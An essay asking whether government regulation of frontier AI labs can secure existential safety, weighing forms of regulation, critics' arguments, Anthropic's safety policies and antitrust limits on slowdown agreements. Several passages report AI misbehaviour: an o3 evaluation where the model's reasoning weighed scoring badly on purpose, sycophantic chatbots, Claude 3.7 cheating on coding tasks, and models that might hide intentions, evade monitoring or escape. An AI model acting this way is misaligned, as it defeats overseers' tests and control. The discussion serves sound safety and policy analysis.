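# Can outside regulation of frontier AI labs be enough when existential safety is hard to specify?

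## Frontier labs, existential safety and the forms regulation can take

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do work as varied as writing software and planning laboratory experiments. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best known. Governments have begun to regulate these labs, and part of the argument about how to do it concerns existential safety, which means keeping AI from causing human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Nobody has yet written down what an advanced AI system would have to be like to count as safe in that sense, and regulators usually enforce written requirements. Outside regulation means binding requirements that a body the lab does not control, usually a government, sets or enforces. Whether it can still be enough depends largely on what "specify", "regulation"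 and "enough" mean.

Even the word "frontier" is hard to define. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) applied it to highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, but conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

### A failure that nobody can correct

Ordinary product safety relies on experience. A car maker sells a model, some of the brakes fail, investigators find out why, and the regulator tightens the standard. American rules on hazardous chemicals developed in much the same way. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) recounts that regulators began looking for new strategies after the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people, and that the federal workplace safety agency adopted its rule in 1992. Bostrom (2002)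 argued in *Existential Risks* that humanity formed its attitudes to risk by trial and error on disasters like these, which society survived. Regulators could not learn from an existential disaster in this way, because nobody would be left in a position to amend the rules.

Extinction is only one form such a disaster could take. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. If control could not be regained, people might survive, but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that whatever situation they were in would last indefinitely. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both name loss of control as a risk, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook*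 (2025).

Smaller incidents give regulators some feedback before any irrecoverable one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100 participants from 13 countries discussed in May 2026, credits the study of smaller incidents with improving how developers specify what their systems should do. It is harder to say how much these incidents can teach us about an irrecoverable one. For example, a chatbot that flatters its user and an AI agent that hides its plans from its overseers may go wrong for related reasons or for quite different ones.

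### Three ways to lack a safety criterion

A safety criterion is a condition that a system or lab must meet to count as safe enough. It is specifiable if someone can write it precisely enough that independent checkers would reach the same verdict. People who call existential safety "hard to specify" may mean any of three obstacles, often without distinguishing them.

The goal problem is not knowing which property one wants. Developers have trained chatbots to give answers that users approve of, and some of the chatbots learned to pander to users' opinions. The *Singapore Consensus* records that this pandering has contributed to mental health crises. Approval was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one cares about, but it is not obvious what the developers should have rewarded instead. "The user's true goals" has no settled meaning when people's preferences are incomplete or change with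 the conversation, and different people want different things from AI. Existential safety has the same problem. A common definition of "alignment" is that an AI's goals, values and behaviour match what its makers intended. Since scientists largely do not know what goals today's systems have, if any, most alignment research in practice deals with behaviour alone.

In the test problem, the property is clear enough, but there is no way to check it. One example is a requirement that a model behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. They quote from an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 that included questions about dangerous subjects and a warning that a high score might lead to the removal of the model's abilities. The model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility that the task was a test and the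 option of scoring badly on purpose. A reassuring result from such an evaluation could mean that the model is harmless or that it recognised the evaluation.

Tests can mislead even when the system doesn't detect that it is being tested. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which people test a system and those in which they use it. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Tests with the coin in its usual place would not have revealed this problem.

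A usable test for dangerous capabilities may not solve the drafting problem. Evaluators can test a finished model for some of these capabilities, but a law cannot use the results to trigger duties that apply before training begins. Capabilities can appear unpredictably during training, and a developer must know beforehand whether the law covers it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason lawmakers have turned to computing power as the trigger. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of training. President Biden's 2023 executive order, no longer in force, set its threshold at ten times that. These thresholds are easy to apply, but compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

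The links in that chain can weaken even if nobody cheats. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), nearly every major AI regulation in force or in draft in early 2025 assumed that bigger initial training runs were the main source of progress, and recent events had already undermined that assumption. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Winter and Bullock use the term governance misspecification for legal rules whose terms fail to serve their purpose. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a sensible partial remedy in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, which is to treat the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny and to provide a way to update it.

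Under Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once people or systems gain something by scoring well on it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, applies this to AI oversight and argues that a regulator who replaces each test that stops tracking safety with a new one will always be behind.

Engineers already separate the goal problem from the test problem. The *Singapore Consensus* glossary defines validation as the question "did I build the right system?" and verification as the question "did I build the system right?" The drafting problem is one for lawyers. Separating these problems matters in practice because better science might solve the test problem while people still disagree about the goal, and an excellent laboratory test may be of little use to an inspector who has to decide a case before the model exists.

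### The forms of regulation

Coglianese and Lazer classify regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. Prescriptive rules, which they call "technology-based", dictate what the firm does. Performance standards set a result and let the firm choose the method. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage and requires the firm to write, follow and document its own plan for controlling risk. For example, a management-based rule requires each American meat processing plant to analyse the hazards in its process, identify the points at which it can remove or reduce them, set its own limits there and keep records.

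The table adds the other forms of regulation proposed for AI. The examples are simplified, and the number in the performance standard is invented.

| Form | Example for AI | Does it need a specified safety criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | Developers must use human feedback to fine-tune every model | Yes, indirectly: drafters must know which conduct makes a system safe enough |
| Performance standard | A model may assist with at most one in 10,000 test requests for help with a biological weapon | Yes, together with a way to measure the result |
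| Broad principle | "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" | No, but somebody must judge each case later |
| Management-based rule | A lab must write, follow and document a plan for controlling catastrophic risk | No, a general grasp of the goal is enough |
| Safety case (a structured argument with evidence, made by the developer, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) | Before release, a lab must submit its case that the model cannot evade monitoring | Not in the law itself: the developer proposes one and a reviewer must accept or reject it |
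| Licence | Only developers who submit to oversight may train the riskiest models | It depends on the conditions for getting the licence |
| Liability | A court orders a lab to compensate people whom its model has harmed | No, though a court may have to decide what reasonable care was |
| Cap or ban | Nobody may train a model with more than a fixed amount of computing power | No, only a definition of the activity |

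The fine-tuning rule and the "safe and secure" principle come from Schuett and colleagues, who note that some scholars treat "principle-based", "performance-based" and "management-based" as near synonyms. The differences between them matter for existential safety because a performance standard is worthless without a measurable result, while a legislature can enact a principle or a planning duty without one.

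Prescriptive rules and performance standards suffer most when regulators lack a criterion for safety. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that they also suit general-purpose AI badly because regulation relies on generalising about a fairly stable class of products with fairly well-understood problems. An AI-assisted car brake can take the same test as any other brake, but a model that people use for research, coding and many other tasks belongs to no such class. They prefer management-based rules, which they compare to a leash because the technology can roam while a human keeps hold of it. The argument about variety seems right. The comparison applies less well to loss of control, because people can still tighten oversight after the harms they discuss, such as a fatal collision involving a self-driving car or a biased hiring algorithm, but not after they have lost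 control of the system.

The forms marked "no" in the table leave safety to be judged later or by someone else. Under a principle, the regulator judges it case by case, which Schuett and colleagues expect to be costlier and less predictable than checking compliance with a rule. They would still start with principles under close oversight and move towards rules as knowledge grows. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recommends a similar start for the United Kingdom, with requirements that do not dictate how firms meet them. Under a management-based rule, the firm does much of the judging. Coglianese and Lazer think this form is most promising where firms differ widely and regulators cannot measure the outcome, conditions that closely match frontier AI. But they say the regulator must find a way to make firms take the public goal seriously in their planning and then carry out the plans. Otherwise,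 firms will probably not implement costly plans in ways that serve the public.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes reserving potentially risky training runs for developers who accept oversight. The effect of such a licence depends on what the licensing body requires, which could be a fixed test score, a safety case or merely a completed form.

Liability is a weak safeguard against existential harm because it applies after the harm, which may exceed what a lab could ever pay. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case. Liability can still improve existential safety if the precautions labs take to avoid paying for smaller harms also help prevent existential ones. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes relying on tort liability (lawsuits over harm) in particular, but accepts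 that developers must bear at least some of the costs they impose on others.

A ban avoids both the goal problem and the test problem. When Italy's data protection authority prohibited ChatGPT in 2023, it did not have to define a safe chatbot. But a ban also loses whatever good the activity would have done. The drafting problem remains too, since a cap on training compute relies on the same increasingly outdated proxy as a compute threshold.

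### Enough alone, necessary, or helpful

"Regulation can suffice" can express three claims of very different strength. The first is that regulation is enough alone, so that the right rules, properly enforced, would ensure existential safety even at a lab whose leaders did not care about it. The second is that regulation is necessary, so that labs will not be safe without it. The third and most modest is that regulation helps by making disaster less likely.

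To show that regulation helps, one must compare labs that have rules with labs that don't, and to show that it is necessary, one must show that labs left to themselves fall short. Showing that regulation is enough alone requires much more, because one must rule out the ways an indifferent lab could obey every rule and still lose control of a system. The lack of a safety criterion is a bigger problem for this last claim than for the other two. The same claim is at issue in the online forum debate that posed the question, where the proposed rival to regulation is buy-in, meaning that a lab's leaders and staff understand a risk and want to prevent it, beyond what anyone makes them do.

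Evidence that regulation is needed is often mistaken for evidence that it would be enough. Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 that included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, judged that self-regulation was unlikely to protect the public sufficiently and that government intervention would be needed. This does not establish that the intervention would be enough. The paper presents frontier regulation as one part of a broader policy portfolio, though largely because AI raises other problems as well.

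### Cooperative and adversarial engagement

Anyone outside government who wants a lab to be safer also has to choose how to engage with it. Cooperative engagement relies on the lab's goodwill and includes sharing information, giving advice, doing joint research or working for the lab, for example as a researcher on its safety team. Adversarial engagement includes compulsion, litigation, public pressure or refusing to work with the lab. For example, a campaigner might lobby for a law that the lab opposes. The same person can do both, at least for a while.

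Outside regulation is adversarial because it compels labs to act, but some forms need more cooperation from the lab than others. A ban only requires the lab to obey. A safety case or a management plan depends on knowledge that the lab's engineers have and the regulator mostly lacks. A lab that complies grudgingly can submit a document that meets every formal requirement but leaves out what its engineers are worried about.

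## The argument that written rules cannot capture existential safety

Grudging compliance is the starting point of an argument that outside regulation can never be enough. The people who make it mostly take the danger of extinction seriously and think that labs are too careless, but they doubt that a government could write rules that would make an indifferent lab safe. No single author sets out the whole argument. Pieced together from several of them, it goes like this:

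1. People who do not share the purpose of a safety rule will satisfy its wording and miss its point.
2. The wording would therefore have to capture safety completely, but nobody can write down in advance what an AI system should do if its job is to invent new things.
3. A list of prohibitions cannot fill the gap, because a capable system will find loopholes in the list and nobody knows how to make it respect the intention behind it.
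4. Regulators cannot improve the wording by trial and error, because a system must behave well the first time it has a real chance to take control.
5. What remains is skilled judgement about each system, which a rule cannot supply.

The conclusion is that the people who run a lab must themselves understand the danger and want to prevent it.

### Staff who follow the letter of a rule

In *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023), Raymond Arnold, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, described how staff can defeat a safety process. His example was a plan, similar to one OpenAI had put forward, in which a lab uses weak AI to learn how to control stronger AI, makes its systems more powerful step by step, and pauses if the next step looks too dangerous. Arnold argued that even if the techniques work, the plan fails unless everyone with any power at the lab, including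 the leading engineers, treats being ready to stop as one of their main jobs.

Arnold saw many ways for this to go wrong. Careful work is slow and annoying, and staff who don't believe in the danger will look for ways round the procedures. Engineers also know that some procedures are only for show. People can easily miss warning signs when noticing them would mean abandoning a major project. Researchers who disagree with a pause can take their knowledge to a less careful company. Arnold therefore wanted staff to accept the spirit of the process as well as the letter, and wanted leaders to treat this as one of their top three priorities, though he admitted that he might not be able to argue persuasively for that number.

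Arnold thought biology labs that work with dangerous viruses were a useful comparison. A former lab worker had told him that staff put in as little safety effort as they can get away with, and that leaders try to get their lab into the lowest safety category they can argue for. In a comment under the post, he added that, according to other people in biology, staff find some rules excessive, such as washing their hands for a full 15 minutes after getting something on them. They conclude that the rules were written mainly to avoid blame, and learn to ignore them. Another commenter's wife had worked in a high-security lab with the virus that causes COVID-19. Entry required about a month of safety training and an exam, but people still put off replacing the filters and batteries in their protective suits, and often stayed all night without proper sleep to finish an experiment.

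Arnold also discussed regulation in his comment, where he expected a backlash against rules that make no sense to the people who have to follow them. He thought that even the most useful regulations he could imagine, carried out by real bureaucracies, would fall short of safe practice, though he offered this as a judgement and didn't work through an example. He granted that simply imposing a lot of restrictions wasn't an obviously crazy idea, since he wanted AI to develop more slowly across the board. This is a large concession, because a rule that only slows labs down doesn't have to capture what safety is.

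The laboratory stories are few and second-hand, so they are weaker evidence than research on dangerous industries. They also count against the argument's conclusion. The people in the COVID-19 lab had advanced degrees, knew what they were handling and had good reason not to catch it. They still grew careless, and the commenter thought this was because nothing bad had happened so far. Understanding the danger and caring about it did not keep them careful, and may not keep an AI lab careful either. Arnold himself says the commitment of a lab's leaders is only one of the things a reliable lab needs.

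People who share a rule's purpose may still bend it if following it would hurt them too much. Holden Karnofsky, who works on Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, describes this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the previous version of the policy, declaring that a model had certain dangerous abilities could have required the company to pause. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked them, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, lists this incentive among the company's reasons for rewriting the policy. Outside regulation could at least give the decision to someone who loses nothing by making it. One commenter under Arnold's post went further and argued that companies mostly develop careful cultures because regulators force them to.

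### A specification for something new

Gaming a rule would do little harm if its wording covered everything that mattered. In some industries the wording comes close. A commenter under *High reliability orgs and AI companies*, another of Arnold's posts, said that checklists help in aviation and medicine because people understand those fields well, and that AI research is mostly not so well understood.

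Steven Byrnes explains the difference in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any mental work a capable person can. Byrnes was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had complained that people worried about extinction were foolish to reject the safety practices of other engineering fields. Achiam wanted somebody to write a specification, hundreds of pages long, of how an AI should behave in each application and how much error was acceptable.

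Byrnes is now an AI safety researcher, but he used to be a physicist at an engineering firm. His colleagues there built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, which had to work inside the sun's corona. He doesn't claim to be an expert on such projects, but he saw what they involved:

- The engineers know exactly what the device should do in every situation they care about.
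- They know what conditions it will meet, including heat, vibration and people trying to sabotage it.
- They understand it well enough to predict its performance from the tolerances of its parts, and they allow for parts that fail.
- They compare these predictions with simulations and laboratory tests. A simple pass is not enough, because they want large amounts of data that might reveal a problem nobody had thought of.
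- They run realistic full-scale tests if they can.
- They verify the finished work against the specification, and validate the specification itself.
- They are competent people who care about getting things right when nobody is watching, and their organisation investigates faults and near misses.

Only some of the items on the list are paperwork. The last is close to buy-in, which suggests that high-reliability engineers need both a specification and people who care.

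A specification for a sensor can state how often it must report a quantity and how much noise is allowed. Byrnes asks what the equivalent would be for an AI whose owner tells it to found and run an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody could have given Bezos instructions in 1994 for running a modern cloud computing business, because he and his employees had not yet invented it. An AI that did the same kind of work would be valuable because it did things nobody could have specified in advance. It would also make decisions too quickly and on too large a scale for people to track whether they were good.

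This argument is convincing if a specification has to describe everything the system should do, but safety may require much less. For example, an engineer can design a bridge that stays up without knowing why people will cross it.

Labs already write long specifications of how their models should behave. A commenter under Byrnes's essay pointed out that much of the safety work on current chatbots consists of writing down what a model should do when a user asks for a biological weapon, wants medical advice or asks whether it is conscious. These documents grow as the models improve. The commenter broadly agreed with Byrnes about AGI, but thought that current practice would better persuade people who distrust abstract arguments about the future. Byrnes still thinks that people who write such specifications to prevent extinction are wasting their time.

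The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that writing the instructions is the easiest part of giving an AI safe motives. The sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* divides the task into four steps. Developers must get the AI to follow instructions in situations where they can safely test it, make sure it is not faking, make sure it will still obey when disobedience could be catastrophic, and write instructions that rule out dangerous behaviour. Carlsmith argues that most of the behaviour that could lead to a takeover, such as killing people, sabotaging research or escaping from the lab's computers, plainly violates any reasonable instruction. This is his reply to earlier writers, who worried a great deal that a machine would carry out a badly worded instruction, as the gods granted King Midas's wish. If AI does kill everyone, his best guess is that it will have been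 disobeying its instructions. He makes an exception for subtler cases, including some kinds of manipulation.

If Carlsmith is right, the obstacle is mostly the difficulty of testing compliance. A rule such as "do not take over the world" is easy to write, but nobody yet knows how to find out whether a given system would follow it. This makes it hard for a regulator to set a performance standard.

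### Prohibitions and their loopholes

Byrnes anticipates the objection that a specification need only list what the AI must not do, such as breaking the law. He answers that if developers build an AI to obey the letter of the prohibitions, a smart system that is trying to get things done will find and exploit loopholes, no matter how long the list is. If they build it to obey the spirit, a single line saying "Don't do bad things" would be enough. He sees no reason why an AI that reliably respected the spirit of 300 pages would be easier to build than one that respected the spirit of that line, and nobody knows how to build either.

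The dilemma is a good argument about how to make a system obey, but it overlooks other uses of a list. A detailed list gives independent inspectors something to compare with the system's behaviour, whereas they could hardly prove that a system had broken the rule "Don't do bad things". It can also help a system that respects the spirit of its instructions to know which of its makers' aims comes first when they conflict. As another commenter noted, human law already works this way. Statutes leave a great deal unsaid, and courts deal with cases the drafters did not foresee. However, courts can take their time because the people they judge can rarely do irreversible harm to everyone else in the meantime.

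Another commenter recommended the methods of Nancy Leveson, who studies how to prevent industrial accidents. In her approach, engineers specify the outcomes they want to avoid and the states in which something beyond the system's control could cause those outcomes. They don't have to specify everything the system does. If lightning would destroy a device, its designers must prevent the state "outside during a thunderstorm." For AI, the outcome might be loss of control, and one of the states might be that a model can reach the computers that store it while nobody is monitoring it.

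Anton Troynikov made a similar suggestion under the same essay. Nobody can predict what an AI version of Bezos would do, but the physical resources it runs on have known properties. Engineers could limit its computing power and electricity, or build a switch that cuts power to its data centre and isn't connected to any network.

These proposals avoid Byrnes's dilemma because they restrict the system's situation and do not depend on its motives. An inspector can check whether a switch works, but the switch is useful only if somebody realises in time that they need it and the AI has not already copied itself elsewhere. A list of dangerous states covers only the dangers its writers thought of. The restrictions also require people to give up more useful work as AI improves. Carlsmith points out that people can mostly avoid giving an AI opportunities to go badly wrong if they keep it locked up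 or use it only for a narrow set of tasks. The more useful work they want from it, the less they can rely on this. Governments could write such rules today, but they would have to keep enforcing them against systems that could make their owners enormously rich. Byrnes calls the incentive to build an AI that can run companies by itself "quadrillion-dollar".

### No second attempt

A regulator could start with a crude list and improve it after each failure, as regulators of chemicals and cars have done, if the failures were survivable. Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers need to know how an AI will behave when it has a chance of taking control, but they can safely observe it only when it has none.

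This alone might not be so hard. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, even if the friend has never had one, and engineers have got some complex projects right at the first critical attempt, including the moon landing. He lists five things that make the problem harder with AI:

- People may not be able to tell good behaviour from bad when a system does complicated work in a field they don't understand.
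- Even if they can tell, they may not know how to produce the good behaviour. Labs still struggle to stop users from tricking models into breaking their rules.
- They cannot recreate some of the conditions that an AI will meet, such as a world in which somebody has cured cancer.
- The AI may be trying to mislead them.
- They do not understand how its internal workings produce its behaviour.

A commenter suggested to Byrnes that engineers could still aim for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as making a model withstand a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compared this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. A car that is almost perfectly reliable there may fail when someone drives it fast in cold rain. He also doesn't think that gradual progress solves the problem. If people feared that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere,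 they would learn little from setting off one a tenth as powerful and finding the atmosphere intact.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* replies directly to this pessimism. It accepts that researchers will probably not understand alignment well enough in time, and proposes catching and correcting misaligned models anyway. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model as well as they can, then look for signs of misalignment in many largely independent ways, such as studying its internal workings, trying to provoke it into bad behaviour and monitoring it after release. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again. They repeat this until the signs disappear, or until repeated failures convince them that they need a different plan. For example, tests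 on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, a model now several generations old, showed it cheating on coding tasks, and Anthropic partly fixed this by adjusting the training.

A misaligned model would have to get past all of these checks at once. It would have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and any internal signals that researchers can read, and tell real opportunities from staged ones. Anthropic expects about half a dozen well-made checks to be enough for systems roughly as capable as human experts. If so, developers can use trial and error on those systems after all, because they will find mistakes before they become irreversible.

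Anthropic acknowledges that this approach provides no highly confident, principled argument that a model is safe. Each round of testing and retraining also favours models that pass the checks, and some may pass because they have become better at hiding problems. Developers might be able to repeat the process thousands of times without much harm if they had a full set of excellent checks, but even a handful of repetitions could be too many if they had only two or three. Anthropic expects its assumptions to start failing once systems are substantially better than people at reasoning. The plan may also need competitive conditions and regulation that give developers enough time for the work, so this reply to the pessimists may itself depend on regulation, though of a kind that doesn't have to define safety.

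Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more worried about how long the early success will last. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but argues that labs have so far met only the easy versions of the problem. Humans can still check a model's work for mistakes. When a system does things too complicated for its overseers to follow, they will have no reliable way to judge and correct it. The misaligned models that labs have found were also easy to catch, because their written reasoning revealed their bad intentions. Hubinger worries most about training AI on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, which could reward it for gathering resources and power. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20–25%, and he thinks labs have barely encountered it.

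Anthropic designed the bumpers approach for systems whose mistakes people can still recognise, so Hubinger's doubts do not refute it. But somebody has to notice when people can no longer recognise those mistakes. Anthropic says that estimating this point is "not trivial", and a regulator would find it at least as hard.

### Judgement and "technical philosophy"

Arnold returned to the subject in March 2025, when he criticized Anthropic's whole way of working, which is to run experiments, fix what goes wrong and move on to the next model. He expects this to stop working once AI can improve itself rapidly, because safeguards that hold for a slightly stronger system may fail for a vastly stronger one. He thinks getting through this stage safely will take skill in "technical philosophy", by which he means defining abstract concepts and reasoning about them with extreme precision. People have argued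 about some of these concepts for thousands of years. The definitions would have to withstand a powerful system's efforts to exploit them and keep their meaning for a system that understands the world much better than we do. One question he wants answered is where informing people ends and manipulating them begins.

He thought there was at least a 60% chance that aligning superhuman AI would be really hard. He argued that even someone who saw only a 15% chance that alignment would require a pause of 10 to 30 years should think it crazy to race ahead.

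Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that Arnold was overstating what humans have to do. In his view, they need to build one AI to which they can hand over the work of aligning a wildly superhuman AI. It must faithfully pursue their interests, even on tasks they can't check. It must also be more capable than they are and have enough time to do nearly as well as they could have hoped. Its makers would not need the extreme philosophical skill that it might need to align its successors.

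To build such a system, Greenblatt would start with models that are misaligned, either by accident or because researchers made them so. Researchers would try countermeasures on these models and keep the ones that worked. They would then test how a system's good behaviour carries over from easier tasks to ones that are longer, more open-ended and harder to check. He thought they probably wouldn't have to try more than 32 promising combinations of measures before something worked, as long as the tests were informative enough.

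Arnold objected that this sidesteps the problem, since the dispute is about what it takes to build an AI that people can trust on tasks they can't check. He added that somebody has to decide whether a countermeasure has removed the misalignment or merely turned it into a kind that the tests don't detect, and he thought this decision took philosophical skill. He seems right about where the difficulty lies, but it doesn't follow that overcoming it takes decades.

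By the end of the exchange, the two disagreed less. Greenblatt accepted that careful conceptual thinking might be necessary and that Anthropic's leaders might fail at it, but he thought there was only about a 5% chance that a pause of decades was needed. Arnold thought it moderately likely that such a pause was needed, and conceded that his argument from the 15% figure was not very persuasive as he had stated it. Greenblatt also guessed, with very low confidence, that a well-run one-year pause at a reasonably competent lab would cut the risk from around 40% to 20%. A government could order a one-year delay without settling any philosophical question, but it would be harder to make the lab use the time well.

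Even if Arnold is right about the skill required, a law can give the power to decide to people with good judgement, for example by letting expert reviewers reject a lab's safety case. The argument is therefore much weaker against this kind of regulation than against inspection by checklist. Governments would still have to find such reviewers. Greenblatt said in partial defence of Anthropic's leaders that it is hard to know whom to trust when people disagree so wildly, and governments would face the same difficulty.

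### Labs lack the criterion too

If nobody can write down what makes an advanced AI system safe, then the labs can't either. Byrnes says that existing AI companies lack the ability, the culture and the time for high-reliability engineering on AGI, and that most don't even want to do it. He doesn't know what an adequate specification would look like, though he presumes it would describe the AI's motives or disposition more than its actions.

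Anthropic admits to much the same ignorance in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), where it says that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has become dangerous, or which precautions will make it safe. It describes the policy as an attempt to deal with risks that were not present when it wrote the policy, a problem legislators share. Earlier versions listed the controls that each level of danger would require. Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future systems and asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead. It acknowledges that parties may disagree widely about what makes a good argument. Although Anthropic cannot write the criterion itself, its solution is for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are adequate, possibly through national regulation.

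Buy-in could still make a difference where nobody has a criterion for safety, because people who care about the danger may stop when they are unsure, while an indifferent lab that has met every written requirement has no reason to. But outsiders cannot easily tell which kind of lab they are dealing with. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats Anthropic's retreat from specific commitments as a matter of trust. Even a lab that cares may not stop if its competitors continue. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its own recommendations for the industry regardless of what others do, since the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, does not believe that any frontier company will pause for long because of such a policy, and he agrees that the matter cannot be left to the companies.

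## The argument that pressure from outside is needed anyway

Many others share Karnofsky's view that the companies can't settle the matter themselves. Regulation might create the careful culture that Arnold wants, free a careful lab from a race it would otherwise lose, and restrain labs that don't care at all. These are reasons to think labs need outside pressure, but they don't show that anyone can write good enough rules. To show that, defenders of regulation must also argue that rules can work without a full definition of safety.

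### Whether regulation makes firms careful

The commenter who credited regulators with careful company cultures thought Arnold had explained well why self-regulation is hard, but had left out what makes firms change. The commenter argued that laws expose a company to fines and public embarrassment, and that the company manages this risk by creating the departments and habits of responsibility Arnold was asking for. The commenter therefore predicted that any company with highly developed risk management would turn out to have developed it in response to regulation. The commenter expected exceptions, but thought the prediction should hold for most high-reliability organisations, for biomedical research, and for banks in the large economies outside the United States.

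The prediction may well be true, but it is weak evidence that regulation causes good habits. Governments regulate dangerous industries, and firms in those industries have their own reasons to be careful, so regulation and good habits would occur together even if neither caused the other. A better test would compare the same firms before and after a law took effect. Biomedical research is also an awkward example, because the stories in Arnold's thread about unwashed hands and old filters came from biology labs that had plenty of safety rules.

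A company can also learn to avoid fines without becoming safer. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars that ran cleanly during official emissions tests and much less cleanly on the road. Outsiders eventually caught the company by measuring the exhaust of cars in normal use. That approach would not work for loss of control over an AI system, because nobody can measure it in normal use and then correct it.

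The commenter did not expect a sudden jump to superhuman AI any time soon and was thinking mostly of more ordinary harms. The argument is fairly strong for those harms, since they recur and regulators can keep punishing the firms responsible. It applies more indirectly to extinction, because a lab that learned to report near misses when a regulator insisted may keep doing so when the stakes are higher. If so, regulation can help produce buy-in rather than compete with it.

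### Competition and agreements to slow down

A lab that cares about safety still has to compete. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow it. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called for a slower pace. Anthropic had long hoped to start a "race to the top" in which companies would compete on safety, but Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can also produce a race to the bottom. He argued that companies now had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up.

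The obvious way for AI labs to end a race is to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei on the day the essay appeared. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this lowers the value of a subscription (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They object to rivals agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability," but not to a company slowing down by itself.

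If the plaintiffs are right, a careful lab can either slow down alone and fall behind, or slow down with the others and end up in court. A law would solve this problem, because a company that obeys a statute is not making a deal with its competitors. The plaintiffs themselves do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

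Many antitrust specialists think the law constrains the labs less than this suggests. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, and that the division's current head offered to meet any lab with a concern. Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. OpenAI doesn't see much of an obstacle either. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that Altman said the company need not wait for an exemption, and that its chief lobbyist said it had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

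These reassurances apply best to sharing information. The usual model is a 2014 statement in which the antitrust agencies said that companies could generally exchange technical details of cyberattacks. Mondaq points out that the statement doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, warns that an agreement to slow down can look like competitors restricting output, and that existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover it. According to the newsletter article *The "Safety" Cartel*, the Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the agencies had not replaced them by July 2026. One of the Chamber's experts doubted that the agencies could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition, citing a case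 in which the Supreme Court refused to let an engineers' society defend its ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure.

Labs can therefore probably compare test results without much danger, but an agreement about speed remains risky. This doesn't quite prove that they need regulation. Amodei had asked for something weaker, a narrow government waiver for certain conversations about safety. But a waiver does nothing about a lab that refuses to cooperate. Another of the Chamber's experts went further, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lack the incentives to protect the public, and that the best policy was to regulate AI in advance.

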